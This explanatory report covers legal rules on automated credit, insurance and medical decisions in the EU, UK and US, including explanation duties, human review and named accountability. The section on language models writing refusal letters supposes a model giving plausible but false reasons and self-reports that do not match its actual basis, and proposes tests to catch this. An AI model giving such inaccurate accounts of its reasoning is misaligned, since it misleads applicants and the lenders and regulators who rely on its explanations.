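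An invented explanation of this kind might read: "You have moved three times in two years. With one move, we would have rated you creditworthy." CK could check the number of moves, correct it if it was wrong and argue that moving house is weak evidence of whether she can pay €10 a month. The formula would have been more complete but much less useful to most people. Even a good explanation of the score may not fully explain a refusal, since the phone operator or bank may apply its own cut-off, which the scoring company may not know.

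A company can't just answer that its method is secret, which is the kind of answer SCHUFA gave OQ in 2018. According to the Court of Justice of the EU's press release on the ruling, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company must give the allegedly protected information to the regulator or court, which then weighs the interests and decides how much the applicant may see. The Court also ruled that the GDPR does not allow an Austrian law that generally excluded access where it would compromise a trade secret.

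This right still applies only if there was an automated decision. A customer of lender A can probably use it against SCHUFA, but a customer of lender B may receive only her data and a general description, even though the score may have caused her application to be rejected.

### The Consumer Credit Directive: a lower threshold

A newer EU law, Directive 2023/2225 on consumer credit, helps lender B's customers. It gives borrowers a right to human intervention whenever the assessment of their creditworthiness "involves" automated processing, according to a summary by the European Parliament. Lenders A and B would both have to offer human intervention, because the assessment doesn't have to be solely automated and nobody has to prove that the lender drew strongly on a score.

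Article 18(8), in the text on Lawplayer, defines human intervention as including a "clear and comprehensible explanation" of the assessment, with its logic and risks. The borrower may also give her own view and ask the lender to review both the assessment and the decision. A bank that buys its scores could struggle to explain the logic, because it generally lacks the information that the Court found missing in OQ's case. The bank will presumably have to get a usable explanation from the agency, with which it has far more bargaining power than OQ had.

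The directive also bars lenders from cancelling a signed loan agreement or worsening its terms because they assessed the borrower incorrectly, unless she knowingly withheld or falsified information. This protects her from losing the loan after she has spent the money, but it doesn't help her if she should never have been given the loan.

Member states had until 20 November 2025 to adopt national rules and must apply them from 20 November 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2023/2225* (2023). Borrowers will mostly rely on those national rules, which may differ in detail. (The EU AI Act separately requires human oversight of AI systems that assess creditworthiness.)

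### The United Kingdom: allowed, with safeguards

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR's text, including Article 22, after leaving the EU. The SCHUFA ruling doesn't bind British courts, but the barristers' chambers Cloisters considers it very persuasive. Parliament has since passed the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaces Article 22 with four new articles and puts the regulators' test into law. Under that test, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision.

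The British act's bigger change is that it generally permits solely automated decisions with significant effects, whereas EU law allows them only under one of the three exceptions. The organisation must tell the person about the decision and let her respond, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Strict limits remain for decisions that use health data or other sensitive data. A British bank can therefore let software refuse a loan without arguing that automation was necessary for the contract, but an insurer has much less freedom to automate a decision based on medical records.

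The Information Commissioner's Office, the British data protection regulator, explained what makes a review meaningful in AI guidance it wrote before the act. Reviewers should weigh and interpret the software's recommendation, consider other factors and have real influence on the result, including the authority to reject the recommendation. A review doesn't qualify if the officer routinely applies the recommendation. This closely follows the European guidelines, so lender A's ten-minute review would probably count as meaningful under both.

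British courts could still follow SCHUFA on who decides. The new test is whether a person is involved in "the taking of the decision". If the score is the decision, no person is involved in taking it, however careful the bank's staff are. The consequence would be milder than in Germany, because the credit agency would owe the applicant safeguards but would not need an exception to keep scoring her.

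### The proposal to loosen Article 22

The European Commission also wants to make automated decisions easier, through a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. One amendment would make clear that a company can use the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision. The exception requires automation to be "necessary", and a strict reader could say that it never is if a bank employee could have decided instead. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objects that the Commission is moving away from the general ban on automated decisions.

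The member states' governments seem less keen. Their first compromise draft appears to have dropped the changes to the structure of Article 22, according to the *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups that welcomed the omission. The governments agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). *Digital Rulebook* (2026), a summary of that position by the law firm Lewis Silkin, doesn't mention automated decisions in its section on GDPR changes. This is weak evidence that the agreed position also omits the changes to Article 22, since a short summary can leave things out.

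Negotiations start once the European Parliament has settled its position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. The existing Article 22 applies until a final text takes effect. A clearer contract exception would help a bank that wants to refuse loans automatically. But it would not by itself settle how strongly a bank must rely on someone else's score before that score becomes the decision, a question the SCHUFA ruling left open.

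## United States lending: reasons required, a human decider not

A lender in the United States may let software refuse an application on its own, and the lender doesn't need to meet any of the exceptions in Article 22. Federal law gives the applicant no general right to have a person review her case, but the lender must give her the reasons for the refusal.

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) bars lenders from discriminating on grounds such as race, sex, religion, marital status and age. According to the Federal Reserve, it also generally requires a lender to notify an applicant against whom it has taken adverse action. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) sets out the details in Regulation B.

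### What the refusal letter must contain

Once a lender has all the information it normally considers, it has 30 days to notify the applicant of its decision, according to the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary on the notice rule. An adverse action notice must give the specific principal reasons for the decision or tell the applicant that she has a right to them. Under Regulation B, as reproduced on BankersOnline, it is "insufficient" for the lender to state only that she fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score.

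The reasons must also "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". If a lender refuses a loan because of the age of the applicant's car, the letter must list that reason, even if she can't see what it has to do with repaying. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against her, so the letter can just say "length of residence".

These duties make the lender answerable for a decision even if no person there made it. The lender must explain its model's decision in writing. The applicant can check that explanation against her own records, and a regulator can check it against the model's records. If a loan officer decides instead, the reasons given must be the factors the officer actually reviewed, but the letter to the applicant doesn't have to name the officer.

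A lender that buys a credit score must give reasons for its own decision, so it can't simply pass on the key factors that lowered the score. It must get from the score's supplier any information it needs to explain the decision, which avoids the gap that OQ faced with SCHUFA.

### Which reasons go in the letter

Dana Brooks, an invented applicant, wants to borrow $10,000. The lender's model scores applicants on four factors and rejects anyone below 140 points. Dana scores 112. Compared with the average applicant, she loses 38 points for her card balances, 12 for recent applications, 9 for a short credit history and 4 for income.

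| Factor | Dana's points | Average of all applicants | Dana's shortfall | Average of those who only just passed | Dana's shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Card balances | 22 | 60 | 38 | 28 | 6 |
| Recent applications | 18 | 30 | 12 | 26 | 8 |
| Length of history | 31 | 40 | 9 | 45 | 14 |
| Income | 41 | 45 | 4 | 43 | 2 |
| Total | 112 | 175 | 63 | 142 | 30 |

The letter has to list card balances. An average score for balances alone would have given Dana 150 points and the loan, while average scores on the other three factors would have left her at 137, not enough for approval. Recent applications and the short history probably belong in the letter too. Income accounts for only 4 of the 63 points, so it is hardly a principal reason. The regulation doesn't set a number of reasons, but according to the commentary, giving more than four is unlikely to help. Listing all four would probably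 be lawful, but the letter doesn't have to show the weights, so Dana might think her income mattered as much as her card balances.

The commentary allows more than one way of picking reasons. A lender may compare Dana with all applicants, as above, or with those whose total was at or slightly above the pass mark. In this example, people who only just pass also tend to have high balances but make up for them with a long history. Compared with them, Dana falls short most on length of history, then on recent applications, then on card balances.

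Both lists are accurate, but Dana would respond to them differently. She would pay down her cards after the first letter but might just wait after the second, even though having as long a history as people who barely passed would have raised her score to only 126 points. If the lender printed just the top two reasons, the second letter would leave out her card balances. That would arguably break the rule against omitting a principal reason, but a lender that uses a dozen factors and prints four could easily have the same problem. The letter also doesn't have to tell Dana what would have changed the result, which is the kind of explanation the European Court of Justice suggested for CK.

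This arithmetic is simple only because the model adds up points. In many machine-learning models, the effect of one factor depends on the others, so the lender must also choose how to divide the shortfall among the factors. The commentary allows any method whose results are substantially similar to those of either comparison.

### When a language model writes the letter

Suppose the lender gives a language model Dana's file and the outcome, and asks it to write the refusal letter. The model could easily write that her income is too low for the loan. This is a common reason for refusals and her income is in the file, so the letter would look fine to Dana and the lender's staff. Dana takes extra shifts and reapplies six months later, and the lender refuses her again because her credit card balances are still too high. The first refusal may have been correct, but the letter breached Regulation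 B because the reason it gave wasn't why the lender refused her.

Giving the language model less to do is safer. Ordinary code can pick the reasons from the points, and the language model can turn them into sentences. The lender could also use standard phrases instead of a language model. Regulation B includes a sample notice, which CustomsMobile reproduces, with a section for the principal reasons.

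A lender that uses a language model could generate letters for a few thousand past refusals and compare the reasons in each letter with the factors that lowered the applicant's score most. It could also change one fact in a file at a time and generate the score and letter again. If doubling Dana's income barely changes her score but removes income from the reasons in her letter, the language model is probably generating reasons that sound plausible for the file instead of the ones behind the score.

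Letters are also likely to give the wrong reasons when a refusal involves two stages. If Dana passes the score but a loan officer refuses her after reading her bank statements, the reasons must come from the officer's review, even if the score used the same factors. If her score falls in a grey band and the officer then refuses her, the reasons must come from both stages. Software that always copies the top factors from the score would get both cases wrong.

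The problem is harder if the language model itself reads the bank statements and recommends refusal, because there are no points to check. If the lender asks the model for its reasons, the answer may not match whatever led to the recommendation. The commentary has one rule for scoring systems and another for factors reviewed by "the person making the decision", and neither fits this arrangement well. The general duty to describe the factors actually considered would still apply, but the lender would struggle to show that it had complied. It could at least rerun the file with individual facts removed to see which ones change the recommendation.

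### The withdrawn circulars

The CFPB used to have guidance on complex models. In a 2022 circular, it said that a lender could not excuse a breach by arguing that its technology is "too complicated or opaque to understand", as the law firm Krieg DeVault reports. A 2023 circular covered the proper use of the sample forms, where a lender might be tempted to choose the closest listed reason instead of the actual one.

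The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. The CFPB withdrew 67 documents together that day, mainly because it no longer wanted to issue guidance. *Federal Agency Interpretation*, from the consumer law organisation NCLC, notes that the CFPB did not dispute any of their conclusions in its withdrawal notice. The duty to give accurate reasons comes from the act and Regulation B, so it still applies to lenders that use opaque models. But the CFPB no longer has a current circular that applies the duty to such models.

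### Testing a model on every applicant

There is a good case for letting a model decide as long as the lender has to explain the result. Like the insurers' software, a scoring model is fast and applies the same criteria to every file. A lender can also rerun it on last year's applicants with one factor changed and count how many outcomes change, which isn't possible with a loan officer's decisions.

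Such tests matter because a letter explains only one refusal. If a model refused women twice as often as men with the same repayment record, every letter could still be accurate, and no applicant would see the pattern.

Regulation B's "effects test" used to give lenders a strong legal reason to look for such patterns, because a neutral lending practice could count as discrimination if it disproportionately harmed a protected group. The CFPB removed this test in a rule that took effect on 21 July 2026, declaring that ECOA does not provide for such liability. NCLC objects in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* that this contradicts 50 years of consistent authority. According to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), it is unclear whether courts will accept the CFPB's reading. The notice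 duty is not among the three major changes listed in Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026).

The CFPB had already changed its enforcement before the rule took effect. According to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), it now looks for direct evidence of intentional discrimination. A scoring model is unlikely to provide any, because it can produce worse results for a group without anyone intending it. The CFPB has stopped looking for these unintended disparities at a time when the software has made them easier to test for.

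Banks still have a financial reason to test their models, since bad loans cost them money. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued in April with two other banking regulators, replaced guidance from 2011. It describes sound practice as testing a model before use, having independent experts challenge it and comparing its outputs with what later happened. This applies to models a bank buys as well as those it builds. The regulators expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. A bank won't face supervisory criticism merely for ignoring it. The OCC, which regulates national banks, also used its *Model Risk Management* (2026) to rescind its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models.

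The new guidance excludes generative AI as too novel and fast-changing, so it covers the model that gave Dana 112 points but not the language model that might give her income as the reason. Banks are supposed to rely on their own governance practices for generative AI, and the regulators plan to ask for information on how banks use AI.

Comparing predictions with outcomes also misses most wrong refusals, because the bank never learns whether applicants it refused, such as Dana, would have repaid. If the model is too harsh on people with full credit cards, its record can still look excellent because the bank lent to few of them. To find out, the bank would have to lend to a sample of applicants just below the pass mark and accept some losses.

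### An applicant with an unusual explanation

Suppose $8,000 of Dana's card debt is a hospital bill that her health insurer has agreed in writing to reimburse next month. The balance is correct, the model scored it correctly, and the refusal letter lists it. A loan officer who read the insurer's letter might well approve the loan, but Regulation B doesn't require anyone to read it. Dana can apply again once the money arrives, but that is little help if she needs the loan now. The lender could add a question about reimbursements to its form, but it can't add one for every circumstance an applicant might have.

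The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* applies to decisions from 1 January 2027. If automated technology materially influenced a refusal, the lender must offer "meaningful human review" on request, "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have training and the authority to override the decision. They must also consider the relevant primary evidence available and not default to the software's output. For Dana, that evidence would presumably include the insurer's letter. Her right to correct inaccurate data wouldn't help, because the balance is accurate and the act doesn't require a lender to correct a score.

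Like Article 22's right to human review, this mostly helps people who know to ask. A defender of automated lending could add that it brings back some of the inconsistency the model removed. It could also cost too much for small loans. If 20 minutes of a reviewer's time costs $25, that is small next to the interest on $10,000 but could exceed the profit on a $300 loan. People who borrow the least may therefore have the weakest claim to a review.

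The lender must also describe the technology's role within 30 days. A federal notice is enough only if it also meets Colorado's requirements, so a bare list of factors would not be enough. But the act excludes tools that a person uses solely to summarise or draft information for human review. It also exempts the presentation of information for such review if the system produces no score, recommendation or other inference that materially influences the outcome. A summary that omits the insurer's letter could therefore fall outside the act, but one that recommends refusal probably would not.

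Lenders dispute what counts as a score materially influencing a decision. Under an October draft of the rules, described in National Law Review's *Colorado’s AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026), the law would presume influence if the decision-maker saw the score and the decision matched it. Commenting on an earlier draft, the lenders' trade body AFSA (2026) argued that the ways of rebutting influence assumed an independent human reviewer, while in high-volume lending the independent factor is often a documented policy rule. AFSA describes the business fairly, but an applicant refused under an automatic rule has had no more chance to explain herself than one refused because of a score.

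The act replaced Colorado's 2024 AI law before that law took effect. According to Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026), the act dropped the earlier duties to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination and to assess a system's impact every year. Like the federal rules, the act does more to explain individual refusals than to reveal patterns across applicants.

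Colorado adopted final rules in November 2026. They extend to loan servicing and debt collection and specify when a company may decline a request for human review, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection*. Enforcement may start late because the AI company xAI has challenged the act. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) reports that a court order bars the attorney general from enforcing the act until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's motion.

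Dana can't sue under the act, because only the attorney general can enforce it. Until 2030, a lender generally gets 60 days to fix a violation before the attorney general acts, unless the violation can't be fixed or was knowing or repeated. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objects that the attorney general has promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" without defining them. A lender that wrongly declined to read one applicant's letter would probably not be a priority, especially because the legislature budgeted for only 0.4 of a full-time post to implement the act.

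## Naming an accountable person: senior managers and assigned overseers

A United States lender must explain a refusal, but it doesn't have to tell the applicant which employee, if any, made the decision. Other rules make a specific person accountable, but they differ on who that is. Under many of the state health laws, it is the person who signs the decision in each case, like Ruth Adler's doctor. The EU AI Act requires an overseer who monitors the software across many cases, and British financial law holds the executive in charge of the business area responsible.

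### What the caseworker, the overseer and the executive can change

A hypothetical British lender receives 1,000 loan applications a week. Its software normally recommends refusing 300 of them, and 20 caseworkers sign off 50 files each. One Monday, an update causes the software to stop counting income from second jobs, and recommended refusals rise to 360 a week.

A caseworker can correct one file if she opens the payslips and notices the second job. She is unlikely to notice a pattern across files, because her own refusals rise from 15 to 18 on average, and that number typically varies by about three by chance. If she signs a bad refusal, she risks a reprimand or her job, and a doctor who signs one could also lose her licence.

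The overseer sees all 1,000 results. The weekly total typically varies by about 15 by chance, so a rise of 60 is a strong sign that something has changed. If the lender has given him the authority, he can switch off the tool and send the week's refusals back for review. He probably can't rewrite the software or hire reviewers, and the main thing he risks is his job.

The executive doesn't see the payslips, and she sees the weekly total only if she asks for it. But she could have insisted on a test before the update, and she can pay for more staff, change the supplier or stop using the software. In Britain, she also risks a personal fine and a ban from the industry.

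### How British law makes an executive answer

The Senior Managers and Certification Regime dates from 2016, when confidence in financial regulation was low after the financial crisis. According to the British government's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026), the regime is meant to reduce harm to consumers and strengthen markets by holding individuals accountable. It began with banks and now also covers insurers and most other financial firms, including consumer lenders. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) runs it with the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers.

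Each senior manager has a statement of responsibilities, which lists the parts of the business the manager answers for. The firm gives this statement to the regulator when applying for the manager's approval, and must update it if the job changes significantly. When something goes wrong, the regulator can look up who was in charge instead of working it out from committee minutes.

Under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, a regulator can punish a senior manager if it proves that:

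- the firm broke a regulatory requirement
- the manager was responsible for the activity in which the breach occurred
- the manager did not take the steps that someone in that position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent or stop it

The regulator can fine the manager any amount, censure them publicly, suspend or restrict their approval, or ban them from the industry. A senior manager whose decision causes a bank to fail can go to prison for up to seven years if their conduct fell far below what one could reasonably expect.

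The executive is therefore not liable for every mistake the software makes. If the lender broke no rule, or if she took reasonable steps and the update went wrong anyway, the regulator has no case against her under this duty. A fine doesn't compensate the 60 or so extra people who were refused. They would have to claim from the lender.

A case about ordinary software shows how the duty might work for AI. In 2018, TSB, a British bank, moved its customers' accounts to a new IT platform, and many customers could not get into their accounts. The regulators fined the bank £48.65 million in 2022. In 2023, the PRA fined its former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 because he had not taken reasonable steps to make sure that TSB supervised its IT supplier properly. In particular, he had not obtained enough assurance that the supplier was ready. An executive who buys a claims or lending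 model could easily make the same mistake.

It can be unclear which executive answers for AI. No separate senior manager role exists for it. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard focuses on the chief operations function, but each manager has to take reasonable steps in his or her own area. At the invented lender, the operations chief bought the software, the head of lending uses it and the chief risk officer approved the tests. Each could blame the other two for the faulty update. *Mills Review*, a commentary by the consultancy Grant Thornton, expects most or all senior managers to have some duty to oversee AI and calls on firms to set it out clearly in their statements. That helps only if the statements specify who approves an update. Giving all three managers a general duty to "oversee AI" would add little.

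### What Parliament asked for and what the FCA published

When the Bank of England and the FCA consulted on AI, respondents thought that existing governance structures, including the senior managers regime, were sufficient, according to the Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2023). However, the House of Commons Treasury Committee's *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (2026), published on 20 January, concluded that the regulators were not doing enough to manage the risks and criticised their "wait and see" approach. The committee asked the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of 2026 on consumer protection and on what senior managers must do to avoid being held accountable for harm caused by AI.

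Wiles (2026) reports in *Regulators reject AI "wait and see" criticism* that the FCA, the Bank of England and the Treasury all rejected the criticism, replying that existing rules already apply to AI. Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026) adds that the FCA pointed to its 2024 update on AI, which relied on the senior managers regime and the Consumer Duty, a set of rules that require firms to deliver good outcomes for retail customers.

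The FCA nevertheless committed in March to publishing examples of good and poor practice, and did so on 19 October 2026 in *AI in financial services* (2026). This contains 20 short case studies and creates no new requirements, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026). The FCA's publication covers tools that support staff decisions as well as tools that decide alone, so a lender can't argue that it doesn't apply because the software only prepares the case.

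Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026) summarises what the FCA regards as good practice for executives. Senior managers should own the risks of AI in their areas from the design stage. They don't need to be technical experts, but must understand enough to challenge the people who are. Compliance, risk and audit staff need the expertise to question a system and the authority to intervene.

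As an example of poor practice, National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* reports that some firms deployed tools before settling who would govern them. Staff had no clear route for raising problems or challenging decisions, and adding governance later left gaps in accountability. An overseer at such a firm could see the 60 extra refusals and have no clear way to report them. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) says the FCA found that many firms still invest too little in governance, although 86% of firms now use AI.

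The guidance therefore came before the committee's deadline, but it only partly answers the question. An executive can find examples of sensible conduct in it, but can't tell how much testing or monitoring would count as "reasonable steps". Brusnahan, in *CFA Institute calls for greater clarity from FCA's AI approach*, reports that the CFA Institute, a professional body for investment managers, asked for clearer definitions of "reasonable steps" and "meaningful oversight". Rundle (2026), in *BCLP lawyer David Rundle*, argues that the FCA's findings do little to clarify what it expects.

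The FCA has a fair reason to stay vague. A fixed checklist would be too much for a small broker and too little for a large bank, and executives might stop thinking once they had completed it. The case studies will probably still influence what counts as reasonable. An executive who switched on a lending model before anyone had authority to stop it would struggle to defend the decision, now that the FCA has published examples of the same mistake.

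### What the EU AI Act requires of an overseer

The main duties in the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, concern systems that it classifies as high-risk. The Act divides responsibility for human oversight between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it.

Article 14 applies to the provider, which must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to:

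- understand what the system can and can't do, and detect when it behaves unexpectedly
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system safely

Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. The deployer must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities. A bank can meet the monitoring duty by complying with the governance rules that financial law already imposes on it.

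The provider would need to give the overseer at the invented lender a screen that shows refusals over time, and the lender would need to give him permission to switch off the tool. Article 26 doesn't mention the overseer's time, but "support" should include it, because an overseer with ten minutes a week for 1,000 files can't do much with his authority.

The act requires the overseer to be able to reverse a refusal, but not to look at every file. This is a much weaker requirement than California's rule that a clinician consider the patient's history before an insurer denies care. The lender must tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system to make or assist decisions about them, but not who oversees the system, so the overseer is not a named decider. A lender that breaches Article 26 can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but the act sets no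 fine for an employee who oversees the system badly.

### Which credit and insurance uses count as high-risk

Annex III of the act lists the high-risk uses. Its entries for finance and insurance are narrower than many people would expect.

| Use | On the high-risk list? |
|---|---|
| Assessing a person's creditworthiness or setting a credit score | Yes |
| Detecting financial fraud | No, the credit entry excludes it |
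| Assessing risk and setting prices for life and health insurance | Yes |
| Assessing risk and setting prices for motor, home or pet insurance | No |
| Handling claims for a private insurer | No |
| Granting, reducing or withdrawing public benefits, including healthcare, for a public authority | Yes |

Claims handling is the big omission. An insurer needs an overseer when it uses AI to set the price of a health policy, but not when it uses AI to refuse a claim on that policy. The last row may cover some claims, though. If Ruth lived in Germany and belonged to a statutory health insurer, which is a public body, software that recommended ending her rehabilitation would probably count as high-risk. If she had private insurance, the same software probably wouldn't. Article 22 of the GDPR could protect her in both cases, but only if the decision was solely automated.

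Under an exemption in Article 6 of the act, a system on the list is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it performs only a "preparatory task" for an assessment. Software that sorts a borrower's bank statements by date could qualify. But the exemption never applies to a system that profiles people. A program that writes "Income irregular since March" about an applicant is probably profiling her, so the lender would need an overseer for it even though the summary contains no score and a loan officer makes the decision. The AI Act is stricter here than the SCHUFA ruling, under which a neutral summary like this probably isn't a decision.

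None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation that entered into force that July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in the table.

### Why name anyone at all?

If a company is already liable for its software, one argument for also naming a person is that a person can be questioned. Glennette Kell, one of the plaintiffs in the UnitedHealth case, allegedly never learned which doctor had refused her care. A doctor who had to talk to her would have needed to explain why someone who couldn't walk no longer needed care, and might have noticed that there was no good answer. This argument is strongest for the caseworker, the only one of the three likely to know the file. It fails if the caseworker merely invents a justification for whatever the software recommended.

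People also behave differently when their own licence or career is at stake. An executive can't treat a ban from her profession as a cost of doing business, the way a large insurer can treat a fine. Abarca's fine was less than 0.2% of the bank's, but he had to pay it himself.

Personal risk can also make decisions worse. If a loan officer overrules the software and the borrower defaults, the file shows that she made the mistake. If she follows the software and refuses someone who would have repaid, nobody will know. A cautious officer will therefore agree with the software, especially when it recommends refusal. Putting her name on the decision helps only if the lender also checks a sample of the recommended refusals she accepted, so that agreeing carries some risk too.

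The argument about many contributors is harder to dismiss. When many people contribute to an outcome, it is difficult to hold any one of them responsible, which the political theorist Dennis Thompson called the problem of many hands in 1980. AI adds more contributors. At the invented lender, a supplier wrote the update, an engineer installed it, a manager approved it and 20 caseworkers signed the results, and each of them can truthfully say that someone else could have caught the mistake. A statement of responsibilities settles in advance who has to answer for it.

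Kelvin Wong, chairman of Hong Kong's securities regulator, told wealth managers that AI cannot take responsibility for the consequences of its output, so responsibility "remains human" (The Standard, *AI cannot replace human accountability in financial advice*). He is right that nobody can fine or ban a model, but a company can pay compensation and lose its licence, so his argument doesn't show that an individual must be accountable too.

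### The moral crumple zone

The most serious objection is that the named person may take the blame for something she couldn't control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described this problem in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish compares this to the way the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

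One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve stuck open, but the light on the control panel showed only whether the system had told the valve to close. The operators thought it had closed, and their response made the accident worse. Another case is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude, which they had rarely practised. The operators and pilots did make mistakes, but Elish argues that blaming them draws attention away from the people who designed the panel and decided how pilots would share control with the autopilot.

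Ruth's doctor fits this description well. The doctor didn't choose the pages she saw, her workload or the layout of the form, but her signature is on the refusal if Ruth is harmed. The physicians who signed Cigna's batches are a less clear case because they could have asked for the files. Experiments are needed to show how often reviewers catch such errors, but a doctor can't reasonably answer for a missing page if she had no sign that it was missing.

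The objection is weaker for the executive, because she controls most of what constrains the caseworker, including the workload, the form, the choice of supplier and the tests. The British duty also makes her liable only for failing to take steps that someone in her position could reasonably take. She could still be blamed for something outside her control if the supplier changes its model without telling her. The FCA's guidance suggests that firms negotiate a contractual right to notice of such updates, and an executive who never asked for one would find it harder to argue that she had no control.

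The AI Act's overseer is somewhere in between. Article 26 partly guards against scapegoating, since a company can't lawfully assign oversight to someone without training or authority. But a lender could formally comply and still give one person five systems to watch. When the refusals rose to 360, the lender could say an overseer had been on duty.

A related view is that only the firm should answer for the system, because only the firm can fix it. The FCA partly agrees. According to Mondaq, it has warned that firms should not rely too heavily on a human in the loop to prevent poor outcomes, and should consider changing the model or how they use it. At the invented lender, a diligent caseworker who spots the missing income saves one applicant from the wrong recommendation, but about 59 others still get one that week. The American insurance regulators' model bulletin similarly makes the insurer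 answerable for its software, without naming anyone to decide each claim.

Someone at the firm has to decide to spend money on a fix. If the lender pays compensation a year later, the shareholders bear the cost, and the executive who skipped a test may have moved to another job. The British regime therefore keeps the firm liable and also holds the executive accountable. Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026) says the FCA does not let firms outsource responsibility to algorithms or their suppliers.

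The best case for naming the caseworker is narrower than the one behind many of the health laws. She can fairly answer for whether she read what was in front of her and used her own judgement, but not for what the software left out or how many files she had to clear each week. A rule that names only her gives the executive who made those choices little reason to change them.

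## Diagnosis: software a clinician can check and software that answers alone

A caseworker can fairly be held responsible only for what she could check, and United States device law applies a similar idea to medicine. Software that advises a doctor can stay outside medical device regulation if the doctor can check the reasons for its advice. Software that returns a diagnosis by itself is regulated as a device, so its maker has to satisfy the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Utah is testing whether software can renew prescriptions, which the law reserves for licensed professionals.

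### The four criteria for decision support

Congress created the exclusion for clinical decision support in 2016. According to FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's guidance on it, software is not a device if it meets all four of these criteria:

- It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as a heart monitor.
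- It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
- It supports a health professional, or gives them recommendations, in preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
- It enables the professional to "independently review the basis" of its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on them.

The first two criteria distinguish medical information from images and patterns. Medical information includes a radiologist's written report or a single blood glucose result, but not the X-ray itself, which is an image, or the stream of readings from a continuous glucose monitor, which is a pattern. Under the third criterion, software that advises patients instead of professionals is a device.

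The fourth criterion does most to keep the decision with the doctor. The FDA recommends that developers meet it by stating the software's purpose and required inputs and describing in plain language how they built and tested it. The software should also show what is known and unknown about the patient, including missing data. Developers may choose another approach if it lets the doctor review the basis for the software's recommendations equally well.

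All four criteria concern what the software is intended to do. A tool that meets them therefore doesn't become a device if a doctor accepts every recommendation after three seconds, although her patients get much the same care as if the software had decided alone.

### Three invented tools

A hospital is considering a chart summary, a tool that recommends a diagnosis and an urgent stroke alert.

The chart summary condenses a patient's record into one page. FDA lists patient summaries among the functions that meet the third criterion. If the tool uses the radiologist's report rather than the scan, links each line to the record and flags gaps, it should meet the other criteria too. It is most likely to fail by leaving something out, as it did with the physiotherapist's note in Ruth Adler's file. FDA says that the inputs behind a recommendation should not omit material information, but a well-designed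 tool that occasionally misses a note would probably still not count as a device.

The second tool reads the symptoms and blood results of a 67-year-old man who has had swollen ankles and shortness of breath for two months. It recommends one diagnosis, heart failure, and cites a guideline and the results it relied on. A tool that gives a specific diagnosis doesn't meet the third criterion, which covers tools that offer options. But FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the tool meets the other criteria.

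Whether a tool meets that condition depends on the patient as well as the tool. Swollen ankles can also come from kidney disease or a blood pressure drug, so a tool that always names one diagnosis would qualify for some patients and not others. The software in FDA's example avoids this problem by listing several diagnoses unless the alternatives are highly improbable.

The stroke alert prompts an emergency doctor to call the stroke team at once. If it analyses a brain scan, it fails the first criterion. A version that uses only the triage nurse's notes would meet the first criterion but fail the fourth, because the doctor is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the alert, even if it includes good citations.

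| Tool | Analyses an image or signal? | Time to review the basis? | Result under the guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chart summary | No | Yes | Not a device |
| One diagnosis with sources | No | Yes | A device, but FDA does not intend to enforce the rules if no other diagnosis is clinically appropriate |
| Stroke alert from a brain scan | Yes | No | Regulated device |
| Stroke alert from triage notes | No | No | Regulated device |

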